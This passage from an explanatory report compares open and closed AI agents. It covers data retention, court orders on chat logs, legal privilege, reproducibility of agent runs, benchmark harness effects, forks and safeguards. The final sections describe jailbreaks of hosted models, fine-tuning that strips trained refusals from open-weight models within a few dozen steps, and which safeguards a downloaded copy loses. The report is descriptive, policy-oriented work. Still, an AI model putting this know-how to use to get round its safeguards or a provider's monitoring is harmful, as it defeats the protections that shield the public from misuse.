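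Users of closed agents can move some data too. Claude Code's standing instructions are text files that another agent can read. ChatGPT users can download their conversations. They can also ask ChatGPT for a summary of everything it remembers about them, then paste it into a competing assistant, but the summary may omit things. Open agents are better for moving data mainly because the owner gets the file that the harness itself uses, though even that file won't make a different model behave as the old one did.

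### What model companies do with prompts

Morgan of Ollama divides providers into three groups. Some charge less in return for the right to train on customers' data. Others promise not to train on it but keep it for a number of days. The strictest promise zero data retention, meaning they process a prompt and its reply without storing either.

The large American companies treat businesses and consumers differently. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on what businesses send through their APIs unless the business agrees. OpenAI trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they switch this off. Since autumn 2025, Anthropic has asked consumers whether it may train on their chats, and it keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years. A company can delete a conversation from its logs, but it can't easily remove the conversation's influence from the weights of a model already trained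 on it.

An OpenClaw owner may not notice which terms apply. According to Pogorelec, the new set-up program looks for AI access the owner already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude sign-in, an API key or a model in Ollama. A personal subscription normally comes with consumer terms and an API key with commercial ones, so the same harness could send the same emails under quite different terms, depending on what the program finds. Morgan warns that an agent can end up with a careless provider "without any developer actually deciding to put them there".

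Even companies that pay for strict data terms can lose them. Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention for its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, but a few approved reviewers can if automated systems flag something, and a log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

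The rule affected businesses with zero-retention contracts but not consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a workspace* says that turning on retention affects only new requests, so a company that did this didn't expose its older prompts. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, blocks a request if the model requires retention but the customer's settings forbid it.

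Some customers refused to accept data retention. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, published in September, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation wouldn't run its verified tests on Fable 5 because retention would have exposed its secret test questions. By then Anthropic was relaxing its retention requirement, which Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes to pressure from businesses and OpenAI's adoption of zero retention. Anthropic let eligible businesses use the models without retention while it prepared a new system that would keep logs for 30 days on storage the customer chooses, where Anthropic's software would search them for signs of misuse. OpenAI announced a similar system that would report back only a label for the type of activity.

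According to the article on the two policies, software can't scan a conversation without reading it, even if no employee does, and neither company had explained how its system would work. That is a fair complaint about the announcements. Still, either system would bring customers closer to possessing their conversations than an ordinary log on the model company's servers does.

These offers were for approved businesses. If someone runs OpenClaw at home with a personal subscription, the provider will at best delete their data after a fixed period. Because the harness is open, they can switch to another model the same day a provider changes its terms, but the old provider keeps the data it already has until its own deletion deadline.

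### When a court wants the logs

A court can order a company to keep data it has promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and other newspapers and authors also sued. The plaintiffs wanted to search ChatGPT's logs for copies of their work. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", whether because a user had asked for deletion or because privacy laws required it (Wang, 2025).

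The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the order made it disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. As Willison pointed out, the order also covered temporary chats and the outputs of paying customers' own software, which OpenAI normally deleted after 30 days. The law firm Duane Morris notes that it covered data that people had a statutory right to have erased. The district judge upheld the order. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September, but it had to keep those it had already set aside.

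In this case, a user's legal right, a contract and the delete button all failed to protect the user's data. OpenAI said customers with zero retention were not affected because it had never stored their data.

The plaintiffs then asked to see ChatGPT logs. On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and produce only what it found. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards the courts considered sufficient: a sample of 20 million out of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting what the parties may do with the logs. In March the magistrate judge added 88 million outputs generated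 before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Removing names would protect people less in an agent's logs, which may contain a week of somebody's email, than in short chat questions.

Users may also have to produce their own logs, because in American civil cases each party must hand over relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), from another law firm, Katten, argues that anyone who can log in and export a chat history probably controls it. OpenClaw's transcripts are plainly in their owner's possession. Once a lawsuit is likely, the owner has to stop deleting relevant records, and an agent that tidies its own memory files might destroy evidence.

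OpenClaw's incognito mode, which keeps a conversation out of the transcript and the memory files, could cause the same problem. Katten points out that American competition authorities warned in 2024 that failing to preserve disappearing messages may lead to obstruction charges, though the warning didn't mention AI.

### Whether talking to a model waives legal protection

Two rules normally keep a person's legal preparations from the other side. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. A person can lose either protection by sharing the material with the wrong party, so it matters whether sharing it with a model company has that effect.

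Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accuse of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, discussed his defence with Claude after he learned that he was a target of the investigation. His lawyers hadn't told him to. FBI agents later searched his home and took documents and devices containing about thirty-one records of these conversations. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, ruled that the government could read them. The judge gave three reasons for refusing the privilege:

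1. Claude isn't a lawyer, which Rakoff thought enough to decide the matter.
2. The conversations weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
3. Heppner wasn't seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. Rakoff called this perhaps a closer question, and wrote that the answer might have differed if a lawyer had directed the work.

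The documents weren't protected as work product because no lawyer had asked for them and they didn't reveal a lawyer's strategy. Even facts Heppner had learned from his lawyers lost their protection when he typed them in.

A local model would have weakened only part of this reasoning, since it isn't a lawyer either. Rakoff distinguished the records from private notes that a client writes to show a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared them with a third party. If Heppner had used a model on his own computer, he would not have shared them with anyone, and his lawyers could have argued that they were such notes, though the argument might still have failed.

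Critics think the second reason is overstated. According to an article in Lawfare, a law firm can store privileged files with a cloud company without losing the privilege, if the company takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential.

Other judges have mostly ruled more favourably for people who use chatbots, though in different circumstances. A week before Rakoff's written opinion, a Michigan judge refused to make Sohyon Warner, who was suing without a lawyer, hand over records of using ChatGPT. According to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), the judge reasoned that only disclosure to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one, waives work product protection, and that ChatGPT is a tool rather than a person. The judge wrote that treating every upload as a waiver would "nullify work-product protection in nearly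 every modern drafting environment", a passage quoted in Paul Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*.

In March, a Colorado judge agreed in *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), comparing chatbots with email, which also passes through other companies' computers without becoming public. The judge distinguished Heppner's case partly because it was criminal, while the civil rule protects what "a party" prepares. Heppner had also acted separately from his lawyer, while Morgan was representing himself. Morgan still had to name the AI tool he had used on his opponent's confidential files.

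In later rulings, courts have looked at what each document contains. In June a Texas court mostly protected a party's ChatGPT conversations but required some disclosures, according to *What Happens In AI Tools Doesn't Stay In AI Tools* (2026) by Duane Morris, a law firm that acted in the case. In September a federal court in Nevada considered an expert witness's 40-page ChatGPT log. National Law Review's *An Expert's AI History Is Not an Open Book* reports that the expert could keep his questions and drafts private but had to hand over ChatGPT's summaries of earlier cases.

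None of these rulings creates a separate protection for chats. Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026) adds that strict business terms help show that a company meant to keep its chats confidential, but don't create a privilege by themselves.

### Files that belong to somebody else

The closest test of an agent that works on local files came on 2 December 2026, in Airbnb's trademark suit against Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer. Airbnb had given him confidential marketing data, settlement agreements and an expert's report, as the case required. The court's protective order said that anyone who intended to "submit" such material to an AI tool must first certify in writing that they could delete it from the tool, keep it secure and prevent unauthorised access.

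Tillman, who was in a court case with Airbnb, stored the company's confidential files on his own hard drive and let a desktop version of Codex read the folder. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, according to *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026). Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the program access to the files was submitting them. She barred him from using AI on the confidential material, ordered him to move it out of the agent's reach and awarded Airbnb part of its legal costs. She refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case. He could still take an objection to the district judge.

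An OpenClaw owner who rents a model has the same arrangement. Tillman could promise to erase his own copies, but he told Airbnb that he couldn't "independently certify" what the provider kept or backed up.

With a fully local agent he could have made that promise, since every copy would have been on his machine. He might still have had to certify before starting, because the ruling depended on whether he gave a program access, not on where the model ran. The Colorado order allows confidential files into an AI tool only if a contract stops the provider from storing inputs or training on them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has no such contract with its developer, who never sees the files anyway. Read literally, the clause might therefore exclude the safest option, though that clearly isn't its purpose.

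If an employee points a personal agent at work files, the employer's policy probably determines which tools may read them, and running the model locally doesn't change that policy. When the job ends, the employee can delete the employer's folder, but the agent may have written prices, customers' names and plans into its saved notes, and somebody has to find them.

### Other people's messages

Much of the information an email agent stores is about people who never chose to use the agent. If a friend emails the user about a divorce and the agent files the news under "lasting facts", the friend can't see that it has done so.

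The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so if someone runs an agent for private purposes and it stores a friend's details, the friend normally has no claim against them. The exemption is narrow. In *Ryneš* (2014) the Court of Justice denied it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. An owner whose agent publishes things about other people would probably lose it too. It doesn't cover a freelancer who uses the agent for work, so customers can ask for their data or for its deletion. If the data is stored locally, the freelancer has to answer these requests personally. Searching text files for a name is easy, but the agent may have recorded a customer only as "the client with the leaking roof", and a name search would miss that entry.

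With a rented model, the friend's email also goes to a company with which the friend has no agreement. In a passage that Rakoff quotes, Judge Stein thought the privacy interest in the ChatGPT logs was weak partly because users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations. That reasoning doesn't fit the friend, who only wrote an email.

### A lost or seized machine

If an agent's memory is stored only on one laptop, its owner loses it when the laptop is lost or destroyed. A backup prevents this, but the second copy also needs protection. A thief may get the agent's notes and stored passwords unless the owner has encrypted the disk. Encryption inside one program isn't enough, because copies end up in unexpected places. According to Pogorelec, OpenClaw 2.0 starts faster partly because it leaves part of the transcript unencrypted in the browser's files.

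Police with a warrant can take a home computer, and Heppner's records came from his home, not from Anthropic. An agent's memory could give investigators far more than a search of paper files, because the agent has already sorted out the important facts. One advantage of keeping data at home is that a person whose computer the police take knows about it and can call a lawyer. The people whose deleted chats OpenAI had to keep in 2025 were not parties to the lawsuit, and most of them had no practical way to object.

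## Reproducibility: repeating what an agent did

An OpenClaw owner can look at the transcript of a past session to see which files the agent read and what it wrote. If the owner sends the same request again, the agent may do something different. This is mostly a nuisance for home users, but researchers who report how well an agent works need others to be able to check their results.

Repeating an agent's work can mean three things:

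- Getting the same output. The agent produces the same text and tool calls, word for word. A programmer who wants to know why an agent deleted a folder would like this.
- Getting the same score. A second run of the same test gives about the same percentage of completed tasks, even if the agent solves some of them differently.
- Reaching the same finding. Other people use their own tasks, and perhaps another model or harness, and come to the same conclusion, for example that a planning step helps agents with long jobs.

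Sampling settings affect how closely an agent's run can be repeated. At each step, a model computes the probability of every possible next token, and the server software then picks one, normally at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the pick favours likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one. Reusing a seed, the number that starts a random generator, makes the generator repeat the same choices.

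| | Same output | Same score | Same finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The identical file | The identical file | Preferably several models |
| Harness | The exact version | The exact version | Preferably a different one |
| Prompts | Every character, including dates and memory | The same instructions | The tester's own wording |
| Tools and test environment | Identical results from each tool call | The same tasks, starting files and scoring | New tasks of the same kind |
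| Sampling settings | Temperature and seed, plus the server software and chip | The same settings, over several runs | Any sensible settings, if the tester reports them |

Someone checking a finding should deliberately vary the setup, because a result that holds for only one version of one harness may be an accident.

### Why the same prompt can get a different answer

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that should remove randomness from its choice of words. In a test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab sent a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's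 birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. A model computes a vast number of such sums for each token, and if two tokens are almost equally likely, a small difference can change which one ranks higher.

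The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics chip can do a whole sum. When it is small, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine the parts. One user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. The researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and always got the same result, which is evidence against many programmers' view that the variation came from cores finishing in an unpredictable order.

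In mixture-of-experts models, the other requests in the batch can also affect which parts of the model process a token (*DiFR*, 2025).

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the calculations so that they split the sums the same way whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a popular open-source program for serving models, adopted the method. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown in SGLang at about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating text in the usual fast way, then checking it with a fixed method and redoing any tokens that differ. Most of the slowdown would then fall only on requests that need exact repetition.

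These methods need the same model, software and type of chip each time, so someone who rents a model can't use them unless the provider does. People who run a model at home have an advantage, because a computer that handles one request at a time always has a batch of one. Even then, rounding can change when the software reuses stored calculations from an earlier prompt.

Small differences matter more for agents than for chatbots, because every step builds on the previous ones. If each tool call has a 99% chance of coming out the same, a run of 50 calls has only about a 60% chance of repeating exactly. The agent's surroundings also change. OpenClaw's prompt includes recent notes, so a request made on Tuesday and repeated on Thursday starts from a different prompt, and the inbox has changed too.

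Exact repetition is therefore a realistic goal in a laboratory but rarely for an agent at work. But if a task has one right answer, the agent can hand it to ordinary code. aittalam asked GPT-4o mini ten times how many times the letter r occurs in "strawrberrry", a deliberate misspelling. It correctly answered "five" three times, and the larger GPT-4o was right nine times. A small local model that had access to a one-line counting program used it, and that program returns 5 every time.

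### How much the harness changes a score

The ARC Prize foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test puts an AI agent into simple, unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. In November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* listed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That score came from a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard harness the same model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize's announcement, quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

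ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference for the previous version, which scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one in September. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The gap was largest when the model did little reasoning. At the "low" setting, it scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapted one, which also cost less. ARC Prize now reports both scores, the standard one to compare models under equal conditions and the adapted one to measure what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it.

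The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI had already tried the same two features on an older model, which rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. So Astra's high score needed both the harness and a better model. But Claude Opus 5 had an official score of about 30%, so OpenAI's older model was ahead of it with the two harness features and behind it without them.

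Differences between coding harnesses are usually much smaller. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks, varying model and harness separately. Differences between the tasks explained 32% of the variation in success and failure, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The last two percentages are small because the outcome of a single attempt varies so much. If about half of the attempts succeed, those percentages correspond to models typically scoring about 8 points above or below the average and harnesses nearly 3, which can still change the order at the top of a ranking.

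The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the Pi harness and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, whereas GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three harnesses. Inkling, the third model, was the only one that did clearly worse in Pi, by 6 to 8 points.

A difference of a few points may also be chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares swapping the harness with rerunning the same one. On a set of hard problems, the outcome changed for about 13% of the tasks either way. On a test with 45 tasks, that is about six tasks. If each is equally likely to change in either direction, the score will typically move by about 5 points between two identical runs. Some harnesses helped particular models but could make others worse.

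The gaps can be much larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a score of 45.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Some gaps result merely from a faulty connection to the test software. *What Does a Harness Buy?* mentions a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

It is less clear whether the harness changes which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely harnesses agree when ranking the same models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one test and 0.15 on another, though the second figure is very uncertain. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) summarises work by Ndzomga, who compared 33 harnesses over eight benchmarks and found the order of the models fairly stable even when their scores were not. Readers can't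 tell whether a ranking depends on the harness unless its publisher has tried more than one.

### When a hosted agent changes or disappears

In March 2026 users began to complain that Claude Code had become worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on the complaints in mid-April. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes:

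- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released an update that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, after an hour's pause. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every turn after that, and the agent kept forgetting why it was doing something. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
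- On 16 April it added a line to the prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Wider testing later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Anthropic's API, through which other programs reach the same models, was unaffected. But someone who tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 in February and again in late March was testing two different agents with the same name. Anthropic had told users in the program about the change in reasoning effort. The complaints about the bug were harder to explain, and Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the problem at first.

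If the harness had been open, users could have found the new prompt line in the public code and gone back to an earlier release. They might not have found the bug any sooner, though. Anthropic's programmers had the code, and the bug still got past several human and automated reviews.

An open harness doesn't help when the fault is on the model company's servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. An OpenClaw user whose agent ran on Claude could have read every line of the newest release and still got worse answers.

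Companies also withdraw models altogether. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that shares its name with today's coding agent. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used it. After protests OpenAI kept it available to researchers, but that was the company's decision. Many providers offer dated model versions and promise not to change them, but they eventually withdraw these too.

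### What the open parts fix

A researcher can archive the exact version of an open-source harness, with its prompts and tools, and someone else can install it years later. But if the harness uses a model rented from a provider, the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model by then.

Open weights fix the other half, because a downloaded file doesn't change and no company can withdraw it from people who have a copy. Customers can also check whether a hosting company is secretly running a cheaper or less precise version of an open-weight model by comparing its answers with those of the published file, a method that *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) mentions. The check in *DiFR* is meant to work even when the provider's chips and software cause ordinary rounding differences. Such checks would help subscribers to Nous Portal, for instance, who don't choose the supplier of each model themselves.

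Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part of ARC Prize's competition with 72.56%, and all the winning entries are open source and can run offline, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Astra scored 100%, though the two may have faced different games. Anyone with suitable hardware can still run the Tufa Labs entry in five years, but repeating Astra's score would require OpenAI to keep offering both the model and the feature that stores its hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read.

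To make a model's training repeatable, the developer has to publish the training data and code, not just the weights. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does this for its OLMo models, and also publishes checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can then search the data to see whether it contains the answers to a test, which is often impossible with an ordinary open-weight model. They can also retrain the model with one thing changed, though this takes a large cluster of graphics chips. Even with nothing changed, rounding differences usually prevent the new weights from matching the old ones exactly, but the two models should behave similarly.

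Fully open models are much smaller than the leading open-weight ones. The largest Olmo 3 model, from November 2025, has 32 billion parameters, about one-ninetieth as many as Kimi K3. The training data for fully open models can also become unavailable. EleutherAI, a research group, trained its Pythia models on the Pile, a public collection of texts that included a large set of pirated books. In 2023 the host removed those books after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group, so nobody can now legally download the complete training data from its original source.

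Some projects publish nearly everything. The Fields Model Initiative in Vienna, which won the ARC-AGI-2 part of the competition, releases its models, training code and tests under open licences, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The press release doesn't mention the training data.

Shared evaluation software lets different laboratories run the same test. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, an open-source program for testing models and agents, under the MIT licence. Each Inspect test is code that specifies the tasks, the agent's tools and the scoring method, and the agent's commands can run in a sealed-off environment. Inspect logs the model's name, the settings, every message and every score for each run. Two laboratories that use the same test code at least avoid the kind of faulty connection that lowered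 one harness's score from 73.4% to 19.1%, but they can't repeat a test on a rented model that is no longer available.

### Rerunning an experiment a year later

Suppose a researcher gives Hermes Agent, running on a local Qwen3.8-27B, 100 invented inboxes and asks it to find the overdue invoices. It gets 62 inboxes right. With a skill that the researcher has written, it gets 71. A stranger who wants to rerun this a year later will need:

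1. The model file, or its hash and a place that will still have a copy. The name "Qwen3.8-27B" isn't enough, because files rounded to different precisions share it.
2. The harness with all its dependencies, ideally packed into a container, a single file that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The version number alone leaves the dependencies open, as it did for Corelight's tool server.
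3. The full prompts as the model received them, the skill and the agent's memory files at the start of each run.
4. The inboxes, a program that serves them like a real mail server, and a fixed date for the agent's clock. With today's date, every unpaid invoice will be overdue a year later.
5. The name and version of the program that ran the model, the graphics card, the temperature, the seed and the context length. If the stranger's software cuts long prompts, as Ollama's did for aittalam, the agent will miss invoices for a reason that has nothing to do with the model.
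6. The scoring code, with the transcripts and scores of every run, including the bad ones.

The stranger can first check the count of 71 by running the scoring code on the published transcripts, which takes a few minutes and needs no graphics card. Rerunning the agent might then give 67. If 13% of the outcomes change between runs, as in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the total will typically move by about 4, so 67 would be consistent with the original result but 50 wouldn't. The skill's gain of 9 is more than twice that, so it is probably real, though several runs with and without the skill would be much better evidence than one of each.

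Anyone testing whether such a skill helps agents in general should write new inboxes and try other models, since a change that helps one model can make another worse.

If the researcher had rented Claude instead, the package would lack the model file and most of the details of how the model ran. The best substitute is the exact model name, the dates of the runs and the complete transcripts. Once Anthropic retires that model, the stranger can still check the count of 71 but can't run the experiment again.

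## Modification: changing an agent, its model and its safeguards

Anthropic can retire a Claude model because nobody else has the weights. Developers who publish their code or weights can't do the same, because users keep their copies. The licence usually lets users change those copies, and the MIT licence doesn't require them to tell the developer.

### What owners can change

People who run open agents can use this right in several ways:

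- They can fix a flaw without waiting for the maker. An owner who read about OpenClaw's weak checks on approved senders, for example, could make their own copy check the sender's fixed account number.
- They can tighten permissions further than the settings allow, for example by deleting the tool that sends email. The agent then can't switch the tool back on by editing its own settings.
- They can swap the model. In OpenClaw and Hermes Agent this is a setting. In an open harness that accepts only its maker's models, it takes a change to the code.
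- They can carry on a project after its maker has dropped it or changed its terms.

Someone who can't program can ask a coding agent to make such a change, but must trust work they can't check. Security updates are also harder to install on a changed copy, so it's usually better to send a fix to the project and go back to the official version once the maintainers have accepted it. Private changes make more sense when the maintainers wouldn't accept them, such as removing a feature that other users like.

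### Forks

Most forks of OpenClaw are probably unmodified copies, because making one takes a single click and no further development. Users benefit mainly from the few forks that keep a program going after its maker changes course.

Terraform, a program for setting up cloud servers, is a well-known case from outside AI. In August 2023 its maker, HashiCorp, moved it from an open-source licence to a source-available one that restricts competitors. The new licence applied only to new versions, so companies that relied on Terraform could copy the last open-source version, which they named OpenTofu and developed further under the Linux Foundation.

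Coding agents have forks too. Alibaba built Qwen Code from Google's Gemini CLI. Roo Code is a fork of Cline, another open-source agent, and Kilo Code is a fork of Roo Code. When Google announced a closed successor to Gemini CLI, Alibaba and everyone else could still use the open code, even if Google stopped working on it.

Developers who fork an agent get its code but not its name, maintainers or funding. Users of the fork have to decide whether to trust a new group of developers with their email. These developers can copy security fixes from the original while the two programs are still similar, but each change makes this harder. A harness as large as Hermes Agent would probably need a company or a foundation to maintain it. A home user is therefore unlikely to keep an abandoned agent going alone and depends on some larger user to do it.

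### The argument from dependence and power

Supporters of open models also make a political argument. If a few companies control the strongest models, everyone else depends on their prices, rules and goodwill, and those companies gain power over the economy and perhaps over governments. No company can cut people off from a model that anyone can run, change and share. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, made this case in MIT Technology Review in October 2026. According to a summary of the article in *Media Monitor* (2026), Seger thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good.

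Businesses put more weight on competition. In July 2026 Microsoft, Mistral AI, Palantir, Replit and other companies signed an open letter in favour of open weights, arguing that "competition is what keeps the gains of AI broadly shared" (quoted in Cybernews, *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*).

Many of the people in this argument have money at stake. Companies that build products on models gain when models get cheaper. Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to people who use such models. On the other side, Lawfare repeats an Axios report in which an unnamed source close to the Trump administration says that the leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The claim comes from a single source, but a ban would plainly help companies that sell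 closed models.

### What an open harness protects

In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscribers use their subscription allowance through outside harnesses such as OpenClaw. Subscribers could still use Claude there but had to pay extra for their usage. Anthropic said it hadn't designed the subscriptions for the way these tools use them. That is plausible, since a flat monthly price is based on how much a person would use, and an agent can run all night. Users could change any of OpenClaw's code, but that wouldn't restore the old price.

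A more drastic interruption came two months later, on 12 June, when the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic switched both off for every customer, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon had told White House officials about a jailbreak in Fable, a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The order covered so many people that complying with it selectively was too complicated.

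OpenClaw owners who had kept the default model, Claude Opus, lost nothing. Those who had chosen Fable could select another company's model the same evening, while Claude Code users could only switch to another Claude model. The difference would have been much greater if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models. So the owner of an open harness still has to rent a model but can change suppliers.

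Some large companies already switch AI models to save money. Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models, and that the company says its coding costs fell by 90%. That figure doesn't show whether the engineers' work stayed as good. SAP, a German software company, replaced some of the most expensive models in its products with cheaper open-weight ones.

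Open weights give users more control than an open harness does, because nobody can switch off a downloaded file. People who can't afford the hardware also benefit, since many hosting companies can offer the same model and compete on price. But only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that could stop publishing them at any time. Without new releases, users' models would fall further behind every month. Seger's argument therefore holds better for using AI than for developing it.

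### Removing the safeguards

The right to modify an agent covers harmful changes as well as useful ones. An owner can delete the approval prompts from an open harness as easily as add new ones. The ability to delete them probably adds little danger on its own, because a malicious user could write a harness without any checks in an afternoon.

Changing the model is more serious. A company can train an open-weight model further on its own invoices to make it better at bookkeeping, but further training can also make a model stop refusing harmful requests, because refusal is only a behaviour that earlier training put into the weights. An MIT researcher who works on safeguards argues in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that current defences fail after a few dozen steps of such training, a tiny amount compared with the training that produced the model. Many people don't need to do this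 themselves, because others publish altered versions.

A hosted model has several layers of protection. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, told Hendrix how two of them work in Fable. Anthropic trained the model to refuse offensive hacking, and it put a simpler program in front of the model that examines each request and cuts the connection if the request looks malicious. The company can also watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. Most of these layers run on the company's servers, so they don't come with a downloaded copy of a model.

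| Safeguard | Model on its developer's servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, until somebody trains them away |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes | Only if the person running the model adds them |
| Monitoring for misuse | Yes | The developer can't see what people do with it |
| Account bans | Yes | None |
| Repair of a weakness found later | For all users at once | Only in new releases, and old copies remain in use |

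Hosted models can also be jailbroken. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of forbidden request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can at least fix those. Even strong resistance to jailbreaks helps only a little in open-weight models, because people who run a model themselves can get round its safeguards anyway, as CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

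### GLM-5.3

The argument about open weights became much less hypothetical in August 2026, when the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), the company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

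Z.ai first gave the model to selected security partners. It released the weights two weeks later under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Baptista and Chen of Reuters list the protections Z.ai said it had added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Of these, only the refusal training was sure to carry over to downloaded copies of the model.

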